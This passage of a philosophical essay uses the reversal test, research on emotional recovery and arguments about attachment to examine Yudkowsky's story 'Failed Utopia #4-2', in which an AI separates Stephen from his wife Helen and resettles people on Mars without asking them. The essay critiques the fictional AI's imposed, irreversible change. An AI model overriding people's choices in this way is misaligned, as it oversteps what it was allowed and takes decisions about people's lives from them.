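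Applying the test to the Super Happies' offer shows that its parts need different answers. Hardly anyone thinks people should feel more bodily pain than they do, so someone who also opposes any reduction has to explain how evolution, which doesn't select for people's welfare, produced the right amount.

Bostrom and Ord also devised a double reversal test. In their example, a chemical in the water supply threatens to make everyone less intelligent, so doctors permanently raise people's intelligence to cancel the effect. Later the chemical disappears. If nobody would want to poison the water to bring intelligence back down, the increase seems good, even if people objected to it beforehand.

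A similar story can be told about pain. Suppose pollution made every injury hurt twice as much, doctors permanently halved people's sensitivity to pain, and the pollution then cleared. Few people would pump it back into the air so that a broken finger would hurt as much as it used to. This is a good argument for reducing pain but not for abolishing it, because the half that was removed may be harmful while the rest is useful. In 2019, doctors described a Scottish woman, Jo Cameron, whose rare genes leave her almost unable to feel pain. She is cheerful and seldom anxious, but she sometimes notices a burn only when she smells it.

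The reversal test is less useful for judging the part of the offer that involves eating infants. People now eat none and can't eat fewer, so there is no opposite change to consider. The test therefore gives someone who rejects that part no reason to suspect herself of status quo bias.

The reversal test also gives a misleading result for Stephen. One reader imagined someone learning to undo what the AI had done and sending everybody home. Many people would then vomit on the sands of Earth because they had lost partners who had made them extremely happy. People would thus refuse to go to Mars and, once there, refuse just as strongly to come back, which looks like status quo bias under the test.

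Stephen's explanation, however, is that he loves Helen. He doesn't think that marriage to a human is the best possible arrangement, or that nobody could suit him better. The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended this kind of conservatism in an essay published in 2011, arguing that people can have reason to keep a valuable thing even if they could replace it with something more valuable. A mother who refuses to exchange her son for a kinder, cleverer boy isn't making a mistake. If she had raised the other boy, she would refuse to exchange him too.

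Bostrom and Ord's test is designed for quantities such as intelligence or pain, where it is hard to explain why someone would keep the present level. Attachment to a particular person explains why someone would refuse a change in either direction. Someone who opposes pain relief can't use this explanation unless she can show that she is similarly attached to her pain.

### Being glad afterwards

Some readers of "Failed Utopia #4-2" found it reassuring that men and women could meet again in a few decades. Z. M. Davis was horrified that by then they wouldn't want to. He doubted that anyone could stay unhappy on purpose for twenty years, even if everything they now cared about depended on it. The thought scared him so much that he donated twenty dollars to Yudkowsky's institute, then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

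A later reply, written as if by Davis to his younger self, takes the opposite view. It concedes that the change isn't a *Pareto improvement*, which would leave nobody worse off, but claims it is a large *Kaldor–Hicks improvement*, in which the winners gain enough that they could in theory compensate the losers. It attributes the earlier horror to politics, saying Davis exaggerated how bad the separation was because he wanted a world with looser gender roles and less conflict between the sexes. He may have exaggerated, but theoretical compensation is no comfort to Stephen, who is also the person the AI expects to gain.

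Hanson asked what Stephen would think a year or a decade later. One reader answered that he would think like a wirehead. When another reader asked whether that was bad, the reply was that it wasn't bad for the wirehead, only for "the mind who died to create him".

People often recover from losses without becoming someone else, and they are poor at predicting that recovery. In a study published in 1998, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues asked students in relationships how happy they would be two months after a break-up. The students predicted they would be much less happy than students who had recently been through a break-up actually were. If Stephen refuses the AI's plan because he thinks he will be miserable forever, his later contentment will prove him wrong and count in the plan's favour.

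But this changes only what Stephen should expect, and he would still want to keep his promises to Helen. One reader argued that his love for Helen should reconcile him to the separation, because he wants her to be happy and she will be happier too. Stephen might take some comfort from that, but it doesn't follow that he or Helen would have chosen the separation.

The philosopher Dan Moller considered an ordinary version of the problem in 2007. Research on bereavement suggests that many people recover surprisingly quickly from the death of a husband or wife. Moller thought there was something to regret in this, even though it spares people much suffering, because it seems to show that we matter less to those who love us than we thought. Davis's horror is very similar. He fears that Helen will stop mattering to Stephen, not that Stephen will suffer.

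Arguing from later gladness also has a more general problem. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman described a teenage girl who is thinking of having a baby. The girl can know now that she would love the child and be glad she had it. This doesn't show that she should get pregnant at fifteen, because she would be just as glad of a different child born ten years later. Her gladness would come from her love for a particular person and would be entirely reasonable, but she can't use it to compare the two lives.

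Stephen may come to love the woman from the cell in the same way. If he does, he will be right not to wish she had never existed. He could still think the AI wronged him, just as people who meet their spouses in a refugee camp can be glad of their marriages without being glad of the war.

Another reader defended gradual change. He was taking a morning dose of a stimulant, which he called his own small helpful genie, and he expected to take many more such steps. He might end up as someone he would now refuse to become, but he didn't see why that mattered if he had agreed to each step. A reader of "Three Worlds Collide" similarly observed that a five-year-old is very different from the adult he becomes, and that nobody treats this as a loss.

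If a person agrees to every step, nobody else has decided what he will become, which answers one complaint. But the result may still be bad. Someone who raises his dose of pleasure slightly every year, and is satisfied with each increase, could end up like the wireheads in Williams's novel. Stephen didn't have even this protection, because the AI made the whole change at once without asking him.

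Later contentment is better evidence when a person can remember what he gave up, hear from people who chose differently, and go back if he wants to. Stephen remembers Helen, since the AI left his mind alone, but he can't go back for decades, and everyone he could ask has made the same move. When the first ships are ready and the men decide not to leave, that may only show that they have had decades to get used to Mars, even though it will seem to prove the AI right. About half of De Brigard's students would have stayed in a machine they had only just learned about, some perhaps only because they were already there.
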